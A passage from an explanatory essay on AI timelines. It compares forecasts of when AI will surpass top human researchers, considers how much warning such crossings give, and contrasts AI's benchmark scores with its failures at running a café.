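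The assumption of five years' progress matters even more. Wiblin says that replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might make research ten or twenty times faster, or might only double its speed, because the company would still need chips to run its experiments. If the gap is two years, a year of research at those speeds would cover between one and ten further gaps.

The calculation also extends beyond the range where there is human evidence. Adding 7.5 standard deviations to the level of the best few researchers gives 12 standard deviations above the median, and Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends at around 7 to 9. The calculation is a reasonable way to turn a guess about the speed of research into a distance, but we can't learn from past crossings how useful that extra distance would be.

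### 2027 or 2040?

The most prominent forecasts of short timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

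Their simplest method extends the recent trend in research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Their full model, which lets AI speed up its own development, gives a median of February 2027 when they require it to match METR's estimate of the current speed-up. In that version's median case, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. It would therefore go from median to superhuman researcher in about five months, far faster than any upper crossing on record.

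The starting level is questionable. In August the AI Futures Project mentioned early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. Those tasks had checkable answers, though, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at open-ended projects. Both results could be right if AI chooses well between defined options but badly when it has to come up with the options itself.

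The forecast also depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company, Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this estimate that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Using METR's lower estimate for the whole field would reduce that factor to about 1.3.

The group has also changed its forecasts often. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, three methods gave nearly the same date for that milestone, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. That month, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and the other authors gave less. Three months later, they all thought it likely in 2027. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but the August agreement was clearly weak evidence that the date was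 right.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. The 13-year gap from 2027 overstates the disagreement, because full automation is a much higher standard than automating AI research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Kokotajlo how likely AI was to become better than any human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. Erdil said about 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%.

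They differ mainly on whether AI can keep improving quickly with a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, because better AI systems would find more efficient algorithms, which would make the next systems better still. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks the evidence for it is too weak.

The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. AI with top-level taste would then get about four times as much out of the same experiments, so better judgment could partly make up for a shortage of chips. But the explosion Kokotajlo expects requires AI to keep finding similar gains well beyond the level of the best human, even as the easy discoveries run out.

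History partly supports Erdil. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's progress did not speed up radically when its research staff grew from tens to thousands. He also reports an AI researcher's remark that some work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field as a whole has kept roughly the same pace. But the effect of adding researchers is a poor guide to the effect of having better ones, and METR's finding suggests that AI has recently begun to speed up research at Anthropic without extra chips. Past crossings can't settle this, because none of them involved an AI system that did much of the research on its successor.

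### How much warning a crossing gives

A crossing time is also a warning time, the period between AI becoming useful at a skill and becoming better than everyone at it. Chess players had 8½ to 18 years from the first grandmaster-level machine, and programmers had about a year and a half from the equivalent point. For AI research, estimates of the time from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's range from five months, in the AI Futures Project's model, to 3.5 years, using Greenblatt's figures.

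People have less warning than the full length of the crossing, because they first have to notice that it has begun. By May 2026 the best models had gone beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure, and METR didn't publish a set with much longer tasks until November. A six-month delay is a third of an eighteen-month crossing, but it would hardly have mattered in chess, where the crossing took much longer.

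People can get earlier notice by watching other skills. AI companies automated much of their programming before AI showed good research judgment, so people who watched programming had some warning about research. The amount of warning depends on how far open-ended skills lag behind checkable ones, which nobody has measured well.

Some of the people building AI want to slow down to allow more warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Halving the pace would double the time a crossing takes, from a year and a half to three years in a case like programming. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, even a crossing at half speed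 would leave too little time to do that.

### Top marks and a struggling café

AI can cross the range of human skill on a test quickly without quickly affecting work. One example is GDPval, an OpenAI test of well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. According to Wiblin, by July 2026 graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. People graded the earlier answers and AI graded the later ones, so the rise may be exaggerated, but AI seems to have gone from just below professional level to well above it in ten months.

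AI did much worse at running a business. The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it sometimes failed to order coffee, and it bought 120 eggs that the kitchen had no way to cook. Few competent managers would make those mistakes. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though most new cafés fail under human management too. A shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco lost about $30,000 in three months, mostly because of the rent.

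GDPval gives the AI a defined task and everything needed to do it, while a manager has to work out what needs doing, remember it next week and learn from what went wrong. Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. If so, AI could stay well above professional level on GDPval for years and still be a bad manager.

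Even an AI that could do a whole job would take time to change an industry, because employers would have to reorganise the work around it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That seems right for cafés and most offices. The delay is much shorter where the test and the work are the same thing. In mathematics, for example, a correct proof of an open problem is useful as soon as someone has checked it.
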